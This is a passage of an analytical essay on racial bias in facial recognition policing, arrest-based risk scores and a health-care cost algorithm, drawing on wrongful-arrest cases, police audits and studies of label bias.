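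In both cases the line-up was not independent of the software's match, because the software had searched a huge number of faces for the ones most like the face in the video. A witness who remembers that face, or has only seen the video, will probably find the software's match the most familiar of the six. The line-up then mostly confirms that the candidate looks like the suspect, which the search had already established. The Federation adds that in some cases police made suggestive remarks that prompted witnesses to confirm the match.

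Robert Dillon's arrest was one of two cases from the Jacksonville area of Florida that came to wide attention in 2026. According to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology* (2026), police were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. Dillon's lawsuit alleges that they searched with "poor quality" surveillance images and that the software rated him a 93 percent match. That figure is a similarity score, not the probability that he was the man in the images. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. Officers arrested him in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the case weeks later, but clearing his record took him almost a year.

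The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the software for police across Florida, denies that it failed to train officers. It says it teaches officers that results are "never 'matches'" and that they must investigate independently. It blamed the Jacksonville Beach officer for finding probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, solely because Dillon's photograph appeared in the results.

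*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes the other case, that of a 38-year-old father it calls "Nick". Officers from the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office arrested him, and a court separated him from his daughter. The ordeal cost him $45,000. A judge later ordered officials to expunge the case, but a police report remained. A trade press article, *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026), blames the Jacksonville arrests on police who treated the software's candidate matches as probable cause.

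Some people have been jailed for far longer. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after police matched him to a grainy picture of a man whose hood partly hid his face. A white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail, accused of bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been. She could not pay her bills and lost her home.

### How many cases, and what a count can show

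The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026, mostly of Black people. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* gave the latest figure, "over a dozen", in June, before Payne reported Nick's case. There is no official national register, so these counts depend on what journalists, lawyers and civil liberties groups find.

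The known cases almost certainly don't include everyone wrongfully arrested. To sue, a defendant has to learn that police used face recognition, and police reports often leave it out. Someone who pleads guilty to get out of jail, or whose case is dropped after a few days, may never find out. In *Arrested by AI* (2025), the *Washington Post* reporters MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer looked at 23 police departments with detailed records and found that 15 had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. This suggests that the practice behind the known cases is common, though it doesn't show that those people were innocent.

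We also can't calculate an error rate from the known cases, because nobody knows the total number of searches or arrests. The Federation reports that about a tenth of American police departments use the technology, and that New York's department made 2,878 arrests with its help in the first five years. Twelve wrongful arrests would be an error rate of 1 percent if police nationwide had made 1,200 arrests using the technology, and 0.1 percent if they had made 12,000.

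The racial makeup of the cases is just as hard to interpret, because it depends on how often police search for suspects of each race as well as on the risk per search. Suppose 9 of 12 wrongly arrested people are Black. If 75 percent of police searches were for Black suspects, the risk of a wrongful arrest per search would be the same for Black suspects as for everyone else. If only 40 percent were, the risk would be four and a half times as high for Black suspects.

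These cases also do not establish that the software adds to racial disparity, since detectives without it also arrest innocent people, often because a witness picked the wrong face. Williams would probably never have become a suspect without the search, but there is no way to know whether police would have arrested some other innocent person instead.

### Three routes to a racial gap

Innocent members of one group can be falsely matched more often because of a fault in the algorithm, which makes more errors per comparison on their faces. This can also happen without any fault in the algorithm, if police search for members of that group more often or the gallery holds more of their photographs.

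The other two can create a gap without it, as in an invented city with two racial groups of equal size, A and B. The software wrongly matches one in every million pairs of strangers within each group, and never confuses a member of one group with a member of the other.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Photographs in the gallery | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Searches in a year | 500 | 1,000 |
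| Comparisons within the group | 5 million | 30 million |
| False match rate | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected false matches | 5 | 30 |

Group B gets six times as many false matches as Group A, even though the software is equally error-prone on both groups, because police search for Group B members twice as often and each search runs against three times as many of the group's faces. These effects multiply, so if the software were also four times as error-prone on Group B faces, the expected number of false matches for Group B would rise to 120, or 24 times the number for Group A.

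A fairer algorithm would therefore remove only part of the gap in a city like this, though a more accurate one would reduce false matches for both groups.

Laboratory tests provide most of the evidence on errors per comparison, but evidence on the other two routes has to come from police records.

### Who gets searched

Detroit has published some of the most detailed American search logs. In the first half of 2020, its police ran 70 searches, and *Motherboard* reported that 68 of the photographs showed Black people, with no race recorded for the other two. About 78 percent of Detroit's residents are Black, so roughly 55 of the searches would have been for Black suspects if they had matched the population. The imbalance is real, but detectives can only search for people who appear in their images, and who appears depends on which crimes they investigate and where the cameras are. When nearly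 all searches are for Black suspects, almost any false match will involve a Black person, even if the software is fair.

Officers in South Wales have more choice over whom they search for, because they can photograph someone with a phone and compare the picture with custody photographs and other databases. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) summarizes figures for 2025 that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained and *The Guardian* published. Officers scanned 257 adults and 14 children, two of them under 10. Ethnic minorities made up 24 percent of the people scanned but about 7 percent of the area's population.

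Those percentages imply that a person from an ethnic minority was about four times as likely as a white person to be scanned. Population may be the wrong comparison, because officers don't meet residents at random, and Cardiff, where many people go to work and drink, is more diverse than the force's area as a whole. But ethnic minorities made up 11 percent of arrests in the area, and relative to arrests they were still scanned at about two and a half times the white rate. With 271 scans, the disparity is unlikely to be due to chance.

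The disparity arises before the software runs, because an officer decides whom to photograph. The disparity also doesn't measure how many people were harmed. About one scan in ten was for a suspected missing person, and officers used the technology about once every two weeks to identify someone who had died. Officers made an arrest after 48 percent of matches and took no further action after a third. South Wales Police accepted that the figures raise "concerns about disproportionality" and said it was reviewing its approach.

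### Who is in the gallery

A gallery of custody photographs shows people police have arrested, including people who did nothing wrong. Wilding and Milmo, in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, report that Britain's gallery includes many people who were never charged.

Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer of South Asian heritage, was one of them. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that police wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out, and released him without further action. They kept his photograph, and in early 2026 a search matched it to video of a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited, 100 miles from his home in Southampton. Police handcuffed him, held him for almost 10 hours and took a new mugshot.

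Arrest photographs can create a small feedback loop of the kind that can affect predictive policing. When police arrest someone, that person's photograph goes into the gallery that face recognition searches. The person can then be falsely matched to a suspect in another case, which can lead to another arrest and another photograph. If police wrongly arrest members of one racial group more often, members of that group will also be exposed to false matches more often.

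Some galleries contain driver's license photographs, including the one in which Michigan's software found Williams. A gallery of licensed drivers should resemble the adult population more closely than a gallery of mugshots does, but it also exposes millions of people who have never been arrested to false matches.

### Rite Aid

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. Shop staff rather than police used the system, but the case is unusually informative because a federal regulator examined both where the company put the cameras and how they performed.

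According to the Federal Trade Commission's 2023 complaint, about 80 percent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with face recognition were in areas where they weren't the largest group. Stores in the second kind of area were therefore about six times as likely to have face recognition as stores in the first. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the false positive rate was also higher in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

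Some of the errors should have been obvious. According to the complaint, the system sent more than 900 alerts about a single person in five days, from over 130 stores between New York and Seattle. Staff, who had little training, followed customers, told them to leave and, in one case, searched an 11-year-old girl. Many of the photographs in the gallery were of poor quality. Rite Aid disputed the commission's allegations but accepted a settlement that banned it from using face recognition in its stores for five years.

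### Arrest rates across cities

Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues (2022) compared American cities in *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*. Where police had adopted face recognition, Black arrest rates were higher and white arrest rates lower than in otherwise similar cities, so the racial disparity was larger.

This is weak evidence that the software caused the difference, because a department that buys it may also have more cameras, more specialist units or more aggressive policing.

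Face recognition also contributed to only 2,878 arrests in New York over five years in which the city's police made well over a million, or fewer than 3 in every 1,000. Even if everyone arrested in those cases had been Black, the city's overall racial disparity in arrests would hardly have changed. Unless other departments relied on the technology far more heavily, most of the difference between cities probably has another cause. A more convincing study would track arrests for the crimes in which detectives run searches, before and after each department gained access.

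### Whether people catch the software's mistakes

Police forces usually answer concerns about false matches by pointing out that a person checks the results. This check is difficult because a search of millions of photographs returns the strangers who look most like the suspect, and very few of them are easy to rule out.

David White and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists of candidates from a system that screens passport applications. Participants had to decide which candidate, if any, was the person in a new photograph. For adult faces, they were wrong more than half the time. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist examiners with long training did better than both groups by about 20 percentage points. People can therefore develop the skill, but practice alone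 did not seem to be enough.

Reviewers may also defer to the software. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, John Howard and colleagues (2020) asked volunteers to rate how similar the two faces in a pair were. When a pair was labelled as already judged a match by a computer or another person, the volunteers were more likely to call the faces the same. Their ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones did not change. In a police search, officers influenced in this way would be more likely to accept false matches as well as true ones.

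The reviewer's race may also matter. Many experiments have found that people are worse at recognizing faces of other races than their own. If most of a force's reviewers are white, they may let through more false matches of Black and Asian people, adding to the software's bias instead of correcting it. But most of those experiments test memory, whereas a reviewer can look at both photographs at once.

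Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials of live face recognition for a 2019 report. The software produced 42 alerts that the researchers could assess. Operators dismissed 16 of them and sent officers after the other 26 people. Four disappeared into the crowd, and 14 of the 22 people officers stopped were the wrong person. Human review caught many of the false alerts but let through almost as many. The software has improved a great deal since then, so it produces fewer false alerts, but this doesn't make reviewers any better at spotting the ones that remain.

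Choudhury's arrest shows the same weakness in a search of stored images. Thames Valley Police said its officers had compared him with the man in the video and decided for themselves that the two matched. Choudhury, who has a beard, said the man in the video looked about 10 years younger, with lighter skin and no facial hair. The force told him the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but denied that it was unlawful or influenced by racial profiling.

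### What British inspectors found

When the Home Office published its test of the national police database's software in December 2025, it said police were confident that their training and working practices protected the public from the bias. It also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces were using retrospective face recognition. The minister Jones said in a written answer that this included finding out whether the bias had affected anyone.

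Their report, published on November 11, 2026, gives little support to that confidence. According to Bot Mutiny, some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence" and that they needed to make further inquiries before acting. Some did not always do enough to corroborate a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers took inappropriate action because they relied too heavily on the results. The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which leaves people like Choudhury in the gallery.

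CaraComp points out that police did not always log their searches, so it is hard to say how many people the software's bias has harmed. Without a record of the search, an innocent suspect may never learn why police investigated them, and an auditor cannot count the case.

About three-quarters of British searches return at least one possible match, but most of those candidates are probably not useful to police. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 4,006 searches by Scottish police, of which 81, or 2 percent, produced a positive match or a lead. The Scottish figure includes searches of a separate database of child abuse images and counts only results that proved useful, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the Scottish figure suggests that reviewers discard the great majority of what the software returns.

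Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said police remained committed to using it ethically and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities".

### Why Essex stopped using live cameras

The inspection did not cover live face recognition. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. Essex Police has tested its live system for bias more publicly than any other force, and it stopped using the cameras for several months because of the results.

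Essex Police commissioned researchers at the University of Cambridge, who sent 188 actors past police camera vans in Chelmsford. At the threshold the force was using, 55 on a scale from 1 to 100, the system recognized 50.7 percent of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It recognized men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than others.

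The software had a lower false negative rate for Black people, so a wanted Black person walking past the van was more likely to be caught than a wanted white person. The usual complaint is the reverse, that face recognition works badly on Black faces. This difference could make arrests more unequal even if police stopped no innocent people. If the cameras recognized 60 of every 100 wanted Black people and 45 of every 100 wanted white people, Black people would be a third more likely to be caught for the same offense. But watchlists also include missing and vulnerable people, who benefit from being recognized.

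False alerts were rare in the Cambridge test. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that four of the six people misidentified were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. If race made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 4 percent of the time. The Cambridge researchers thought chance alone was an unlikely explanation. The result justifies a larger test, since six people are too few to measure a gap.

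Essex Police stopped using the cameras after receiving the Cambridge results. It last used them on August 26, 2025, and the public learned of the pause the following March from the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). In the meantime, the force had asked its supplier to improve the software and waited for a second study, by the National Physical Laboratory. That study also found that the system recognized Black men most often, but the difference was not statistically significant. At thresholds of 55, 60 and 65, the study found no significant bias in correct or false identifications.

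Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition: Algorithm Performance, Testing and Threshold Setting* (2026) explains why the force decided to resume at the same threshold. The government's chief scientific adviser for policing had advised against raising it, because the cameras would miss more offenders, and saw little benefit in lowering it. The force concluded that a threshold of 55 was equitable. That is a generous conclusion to draw from two studies whose results pointed in the same direction, one of which found a significant difference. The force also says that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identifications, which is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge researchers' remark about the six people.

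Results from street deployments are more reassuring about false alerts. Jennings (2026) reports in *Equality impact assessment*, which the force published, that over 76 deployments up to February 2026 the cameras scanned about 2.6 million faces and produced 350 correct alerts and 4 false ones, and officers made 120 arrests. That is about one false alert for every 650,000 faces, so very few innocent people in Essex, whatever their race, have been stopped because of a false match.

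These totals cannot show whether the cameras miss more white people than Black people, because nobody counts the wanted people who walk past unnoticed. They also don't show who was on the watchlists. Essex does not routinely record the racial makeup of its watchlists because, it says, it selects people using crime data and intelligence, not personal characteristics. Selecting people this way could still fill a watchlist with one group, especially if past policing shaped the intelligence. The ICO has told all forces to test routinely for bias, including bias from the makeup of watchlists.

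Essex began using the cameras again in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports the supplier's announcement that the next 353,000 scans led to 57 arrests and no false matches. At the earlier rate, that many scans would have produced about 0.5 false alerts on average, so the lack of false matches doesn't yet show that the software has improved.

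## Whether the fault lies in the data, the objective or the use

People who agree that a tool treats racial groups unequally often disagree about the cause and therefore the remedy. Some blame the data, arguing that police records misstate who commits crime and that software built from those records repeats the error. Others blame the objective, the outcome that developers chose to predict. Even with accurate records, a tool can be unfair if that outcome differs from what a court or police force cares about. Still others blame the use, because officials set the thresholds and decide whether a high score leads to jail, a patrol or an offer of help.

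A single tool can have all three faults, but different evidence bears on each. If the data are at fault, arrests should differ from independent measures of crime, and by more for one racial group than for another. If the objective is at fault, predicting a different outcome for the same people should shrink the racial gap. If the use is at fault, the same scores should do more or less harm depending on how officials respond to them.

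### How unequal arrests distort a score

The main criticism of the data is label bias, error in the outcome label that differs between groups. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, leave jail, and 400 in each group commit a new offense. Police arrest half of the offenders in A but a quarter of those in B. The records then contain 200 new arrests in A and 100 in B. A score calibrated to arrest will average 20 percent in A and 10 percent in B, so A will look twice as risky although both groups offend at the same rate.

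Suppose a court jails everyone with a score of at least 15 percent. Because police arrest half of A's offenders but only a quarter of B's, a person in A reaches that score with a 30 percent chance of offending, while a person in B needs a 60 percent chance. The same cutoff therefore jails people in A at a lower risk of offending than people in B, and an audit based on arrests would not reveal the difference.

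Leaving race out of the formula does not prevent this if another input, such as an address in a heavily policed district, helps distinguish the groups.

Unrecorded crime causes label bias only if police catch one group's offenders more often than the other's. If police arrested only a quarter of offenders in both groups, everyone's score would be too low, but the two groups would still look equally risky. Whether police catch one group's offenders more often seems to depend heavily on the offense.

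### Arrests for violent crime

Many researchers, including Skeem and Lowenkamp, treat arrests for violence as the least biased available measure of offending. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption on almost 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, and police had recorded each person as Black or white. The researchers counted how often these incidents led to an arrest.

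| Offense | Incidents | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

White offenders had a higher arrest rate than Black offenders in every category, contrary to what critics of arrest data usually expect. Much of the gap comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 percent in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5 percent of those by white offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit had a similar effect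 in Michigan.

Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations. Police may put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims, or Black residents may be less willing to help police they have good reason to distrust. Because most violence occurs between people of the same race, either would leave more crimes by Black offenders unsolved and therefore missing from their arrest records.

A score trained on arrests across Tennessee would therefore tend to underestimate the risk of people in Memphis. This label bias would make Black defendants look less risky relative to white defendants. Label bias can also distort comparisons between types of crime. Police make arrests for rape less than half as often as for aggravated assault, so a score trained on violent arrests could rate a person likely to commit rape below an equally dangerous person likely to commit assault.

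The evidence has some large gaps. Victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019, and the FBI data omit the rest. Most Hispanic people appear in the data as white. The researchers also had to assume that police always arrested the right person. When they adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the racial difference almost vanished for assault but remained for robbery. They warn against relying much on these adjusted estimates, which changed with the set of crimes examined and sometimes reversed.

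However, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a meta-analysis of police decisions to arrest, which found with strong consistency that police were more likely to arrest Black suspects than white suspects. Both findings could be true, because the meta-analysis covers cases where police had already found a suspect, whereas the FBI data include crimes for which they never found one.

Brendan Lantz and Marin Wenger tried to control for differences between crimes by studying Black and white people who had offended together, and found that the Black partner was more likely to be arrested. Fogliato and colleagues call the difference slight, while Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite the same two researchers as estimating that police are more than twice as likely to arrest a Black person for an offense. Even the larger estimate would be compatible with a lower overall arrest rate for Black offenders if enough of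 their crimes happened in places like Memphis.

Arrests for violence are therefore a flawed measure, but this evidence does not show that they exaggerate Black offending. The victims' reports that Corbett-Davies and colleagues cited support the same conclusion.

### Arrests for drugs and traffic offenses

Drug arrests are much worse evidence. Police find most drug crime by looking for it, so the records depend on where officers go, whom they search and whether they let people off with a warning.

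Black people account for 29 percent of drug arrests in the United States but only about 12.5 percent of people who use illegal drugs, according to figures that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite. That is almost three times as many arrests per user for Black people as for everyone else. The comparison is rough because drug arrests include arrests for selling, and a count of users doesn't measure how often people use drugs or whether they do so in public. But for marijuana possession alone, which excludes selling, Black people have about twice the arrest rate of white people despite similar rates of use.

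Two local studies come closer to isolating the effect of police deployment. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) describes research in Seattle by Katherine Beckett and colleagues, who used surveys and direct observation to estimate the racial makeup of people delivering drugs. Police had concentrated resources in certain areas, which led to higher arrest rates among Black people delivering drugs than among white people delivering them. In the other study, William Cai and colleagues used the movement of mobile phones to measure how often drivers sped. Some neighborhoods received more speeding tickets than others even after the researchers accounted for the amount of speeding. This is unusually good evidence of label bias because the phones recorded speeding whether or not an officer was present.

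Minor arrests can distort a score that people assume measures danger. Suppose that in each of two groups, A and B, 20 out of 100 people commit a violent offense and a different 20 use drugs. Police arrest 10 of the violent offenders in each group, but they arrest 6 of the drug users in A and only 2 in B. If a developer builds the score to predict any arrest, the base rates are 16 percent in A and 12 percent in B, so A looks a third riskier. If the developer predicts only violent arrests, both base rates are 10 percent. The arrest records are the same in both cases, so whether a gap appears depends on which arrests the developer chooses to predict.

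### Predicting cost instead of illness

The clearest evidence that the objective can cause a racial gap comes from medicine. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial product that American health systems used to help decide which patients with complex needs should get extra care. The product was typical of software that affected millions of patients. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

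The product predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But because Black patients had less access to care, health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes and heart disease, but one has trouble getting appointments and costs $7,000 a year while the other costs $12,000. An accurate cost forecast will give the first patient a lower score. The billing records and the forecast are both correct, but the product should have predicted how sick the patients were instead of how much their care would cost.

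Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent. They could test the cause more directly than most researchers who study bias because they had the algorithm, the data its developers had used and the patients' health records. In *Assessing risk, automating racism*, a commentary that *Science* published alongside the study, Ruha Benjamin explains that the researchers used those records to measure how many chronic illnesses each patient had and how severe they were. They could then build alternative predictions of need.

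Courts can't copy this remedy exactly, because they have no list of unsolved crimes, whereas a hospital has diagnoses and test results as well as bills. Developers can still choose among the outcomes that courts and police record, such as a violent arrest, an arrest of any kind, a conviction or a missed hearing. The most meaningful outcome is often the hardest to predict, because violent rearrests are uncommon, so they provide fewer examples to learn from.

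### When extra information makes a score worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that when a score is trained on a biased outcome label, such as arrests, adding an input can make it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime. This contradicts developers' frequent assumption that more inputs can only improve a prediction.

Suppose police arrested two people three times each over the past three years. One lives in North, where police make an arrest for half of all offenses, and the other in South, where they make one for a quarter. The person in North probably committed about 6 offenses and the person in South about 12. Offending varies from year to year, so suppose next year they commit 2 and 3 offenses, respectively. On average, police will then arrest the person in North 1 time and the person in South 0.75 times.

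A score that uses neighborhood as an input will rate the person in North as riskier. That ranking is correct for arrests but backwards for offenses. A score that uses only past arrests will rate the two people equally, which is closer to the truth about offenses.

The general result compares the average squared error of the two scores, measured against true offending:

error with the extra input − error without it = V − 2C

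V is the variance of the predictions for people who are otherwise alike, or how much the extra input spreads those predictions out. C is the covariance between those predictions and true offending, which is positive if people with higher scores offend more. The extra input reduces error only if C is more than half of V. With an accurate label, C equals V, so the extra input never increases the error. In the example, C is negative, so adding neighborhood raises the average squared error from 2.89 to 3.03.

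The practical rule is to leave out an input if, among otherwise similar people, it goes with more arrests but less crime, or the reverse. The rule is hard to apply because courts have data on how an input relates to arrests, but not on how it relates to crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrated the problem with 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. They trained one score on age and past arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. They then simulated true offending rates under various assumptions. The score with location did better if people arrested in heavily policed districts were sufficiently more likely to offend than similar people elsewhere, and worse if they were less likely to. Nobody knows which is true, so a developer who includes location is making an assumption about crime.

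They also returned to the health-care example, using an artificial dataset that Obermeyer's team had released in place of real records to protect patients' privacy. They compared two models that predicted cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128, which left out past costs and demographic details such as race. The smaller model identified more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also enrolled more Black patients, whatever the size of the program. Choosing inputs carefully can therefore reduce the harm from a bad objective, even when the developer has no better outcome to predict.

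But leaving information out is not always safe. In an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, a biased official discards useful information by ignoring white defendants' records, so that none of those defendants looks risky. Both results mean that a developer needs some theory of how the records came about and cannot rely on the software alone to decide which information to use.

### A claim that models amplify bias

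Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that models do more than pass on the bias in their data. They examined the COMPAS scores that ProPublica had obtained from Broward County, using three methods meant to compare Black people with otherwise similar people of other races. One gives more weight to people whose characteristics are underrepresented in their group, one excludes people without a close match, and one uses many decision trees to find groups of similar people. Black people's risk scores were 12 to 19 percent higher, depending on the method.

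They then trained a logistic regression on the same data to predict whether each person's COMPAS score was high or low. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high score in the original data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. They concluded that common models make existing racial bias worse.

Both parts of the argument have problems. The first treats the gap as an effect of race, which is justified only if the people being compared differ in no other way that affects their scores. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they controlled for criminal history. But their appendix lists variables such as sex, year of birth, marital status and custody status, and does not list the number of prior arrests or convictions. If Black defendants in Broward had longer records, some of the 12 to 19 percent could reflect those records. Past discrimination might explain the longer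 records, but that would be a different finding from a direct effect of race on the score. ProPublica's older regression did include prior offenses, so it was the stronger test in this respect.

Because the COMPAS formula is secret, the second part tested the researchers' own model instead. That model learned to imitate COMPAS scores rather than to predict rearrest, and the Broward file was not the data Northpointe used to build COMPAS. The result shows what happens when one model copies another's output.

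A model that copies a score can widen the gap between groups just because it has to give a yes-or-no answer. Suppose 60 of 100 people in group A and 40 of 100 in group B have a high score, and the model can't tell the people within each group apart. If it gives everyone the most common label in their group, it will call everyone in A high risk and nobody in B, which widens the gap from 20 points to 100. If it reported probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, the gap would still be 20 points. At least some of the amplification may therefore come from where the researchers drew the line between high and low.

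The article is also too precise in attributing 79 percent of the final bias to the data and 21 percent to the model. The model increased the researchers' measure of bias by 21 percent, so it accounts for about 17 percent of the final total. The broader warning is still reasonable, because software trained to copy past yes-or-no decisions can exaggerate a pattern in them. A developer can check for this before selling the software.

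### When the response does the harm

The same error in a risk score can help or hurt people, depending on how the score is used. In the health-care study, patients with high scores got extra nursing and appointments, so Black patients lost out when their scores were too low. In a bail court, a high score can lead to jail, so the harm comes from scores that are too high. If the court instead responded to a high risk of missing a hearing with a text message and a bus ticket, a wrongly flagged defendant would lose almost nothing, and a racial gap in false positives would matter much less.

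People who blame the use of these tools point out that software rarely determines how officials respond to its output. Officials choose the chart that turns a PSA score into a recommendation, and the threshold for a face match. Equalizing the scores would not have stopped judges in Virginia from giving Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 percent longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score, a gap reported in research by Stevenson and Doleac that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai summarize.

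Chicago's list of people at risk of involvement in shootings had both a doubtful objective and a harmful use. Its score did not distinguish likely victims, who need protection, from likely shooters, who may need investigation. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that because police allegedly used the score to find suspects, it ended up predicting arrests rather than involvement in gun violence. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of who would be shot could have led police to question the people they were supposed to protect.

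The fault does not lie only in the use, because officials can respond only to the information they have. If a biased label gives two equally dangerous people different scores, a judge who follows the scores consistently will treat them differently. Treating people with high scores less harshly reduces the harm but does not correct the scores. Where a high score brings help, as in the hospital program, people whose scores are unfairly low still miss out.

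### Whether any prediction can escape the past

The law professor Sandra Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that the deeper problem is prediction itself. Every prediction uses the past to guess the future, she writes, so in a racially unequal society any method of prediction, whether a formula or a judge's hunch, will project past inequality forward.

Mayson's argument holds even if the records are accurate. Suppose employers have discriminated against group A for decades, and people without jobs commit more thefts. Even if police recorded every theft correctly, an accurate score would be higher on average for A. Neither better data nor a better label would remove the gap, because the difference in risk would be real. She therefore considers it superficial at best to exclude inputs that correlate with race or to adjust scores until the groups match. She wants the law to specify which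 risks matter, and to stop using coercion against risks that nobody can measure without racial distortion. When officials can measure a risk reliably, she wants them to respond with support instead of restraint whenever possible.

Mayson is right that no forecast can avoid relying on the past, but forecasts differ in how much past inequality they carry forward. On the same New York bail cases, a machine-learning algorithm had a larger racial gap in release rates than the judges. Choosing a different label or different inputs changed which patients would get extra care. These choices would matter even if Mayson's reforms were the better long-term answer.

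Benjamin blames the institutions that produce the records. She uses the term "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws that enforced segregation in the American South, for automated systems that appear neutral but "hide, speed, and deepen racial discrimination". In *Race After Technology* (2019), she stresses that such systems don't require racist programmers, because designers can reproduce discrimination by ignoring it.

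Benjamin illustrates this with Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman who went to Johns Hopkins Hospital in 1951 with what proved to be fatal cancer and was treated in a segregated ward. In Benjamin's fictional modern version, the outcome is much the same, even though the software has no rule about race. It estimates Lacks's needs from the cost of care and underestimates them, so she is sent home to die.

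She also objects to the health-care study's wording that Black patients "cost less". She thinks it is more accurate to say that health systems value them less, and that describing the problem as a property of the patients hides who is responsible. She would like tools that assess how institutions produce risk, instead of tools that assess individuals. For example, a court could study which of its practices cause people to miss hearings.

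The structural argument is a good explanation of why biased labels keep appearing in fields as different as medicine and policing. It is less convincing as a general claim that automation deepens discrimination, because supporting that claim requires a comparison with what people did before. The health-care study did not compare the algorithm with doctors choosing patients themselves, and the trial in Dane County found no significant effect on racial disparities.

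Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who co-wrote the health-care study, drew a more hopeful lesson from it in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, a 2019 essay in *The New York Times*. He compared the study with an experiment from years earlier, in which he and Marianne Bertrand sent employers fictitious résumés with typically Black or typically white names. The résumés with white names got more calls. That experiment took months of covert work, whereas measuring the algorithm's bias took only statistical analysis once the researchers had the records. Fixing that bias meant changing software, but nobody knows a reliable way to change the minds of thousands of hiring managers.

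Mullainathan's point about detection is strong, because a laboratory can run the same photographs through a face recognition system at five thresholds, while nobody can ask a judge to decide the same case again with only the defendant's race changed. But detection requires access, and Benjamin notes that most researchers cannot inspect proprietary algorithms. ProPublica could audit COMPAS in Broward only because of Florida's open-records laws.

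His point about repair is weaker, because someone still has to want to make the repair. British police chiefs abandoned a stricter face-matching threshold, and the company behind PredPol declined to adjust its forecasts. Both fixes were technically easy, but disagreement about what the software was for prevented them.

### Which diagnosis fits which tool

Label bias is probably a serious problem for pretrial risk scores that predict any new arrest, because these arrests include drug and traffic offenses. It is a weaker explanation for racial gaps in scores that predict violence. The COMPAS violence score also had a large racial gap in false positives, which biased drug arrests in the outcome cannot explain, although such arrests could still have affected the score through the arrest records it used as inputs.

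When a risk score predicts missed court dates, the fault lies more in the objective and the use than in the data. Courts record attendance themselves, so police discretion has little effect on the label. But a missed hearing counts the same whether a defendant fled the state or couldn't leave work, and jail is an extreme response to the second problem.

In place-based predictive policing, the fault is most likely to lie in the data when a department forecasts drug crime or other offenses that officers discover themselves, as in the Oakland simulation. For burglary, where most records come from victims, there is stronger evidence for concern about what officers do when they arrive. A more accurate map would not necessarily remove the racial difference that Jabri found in the effects of patrols.

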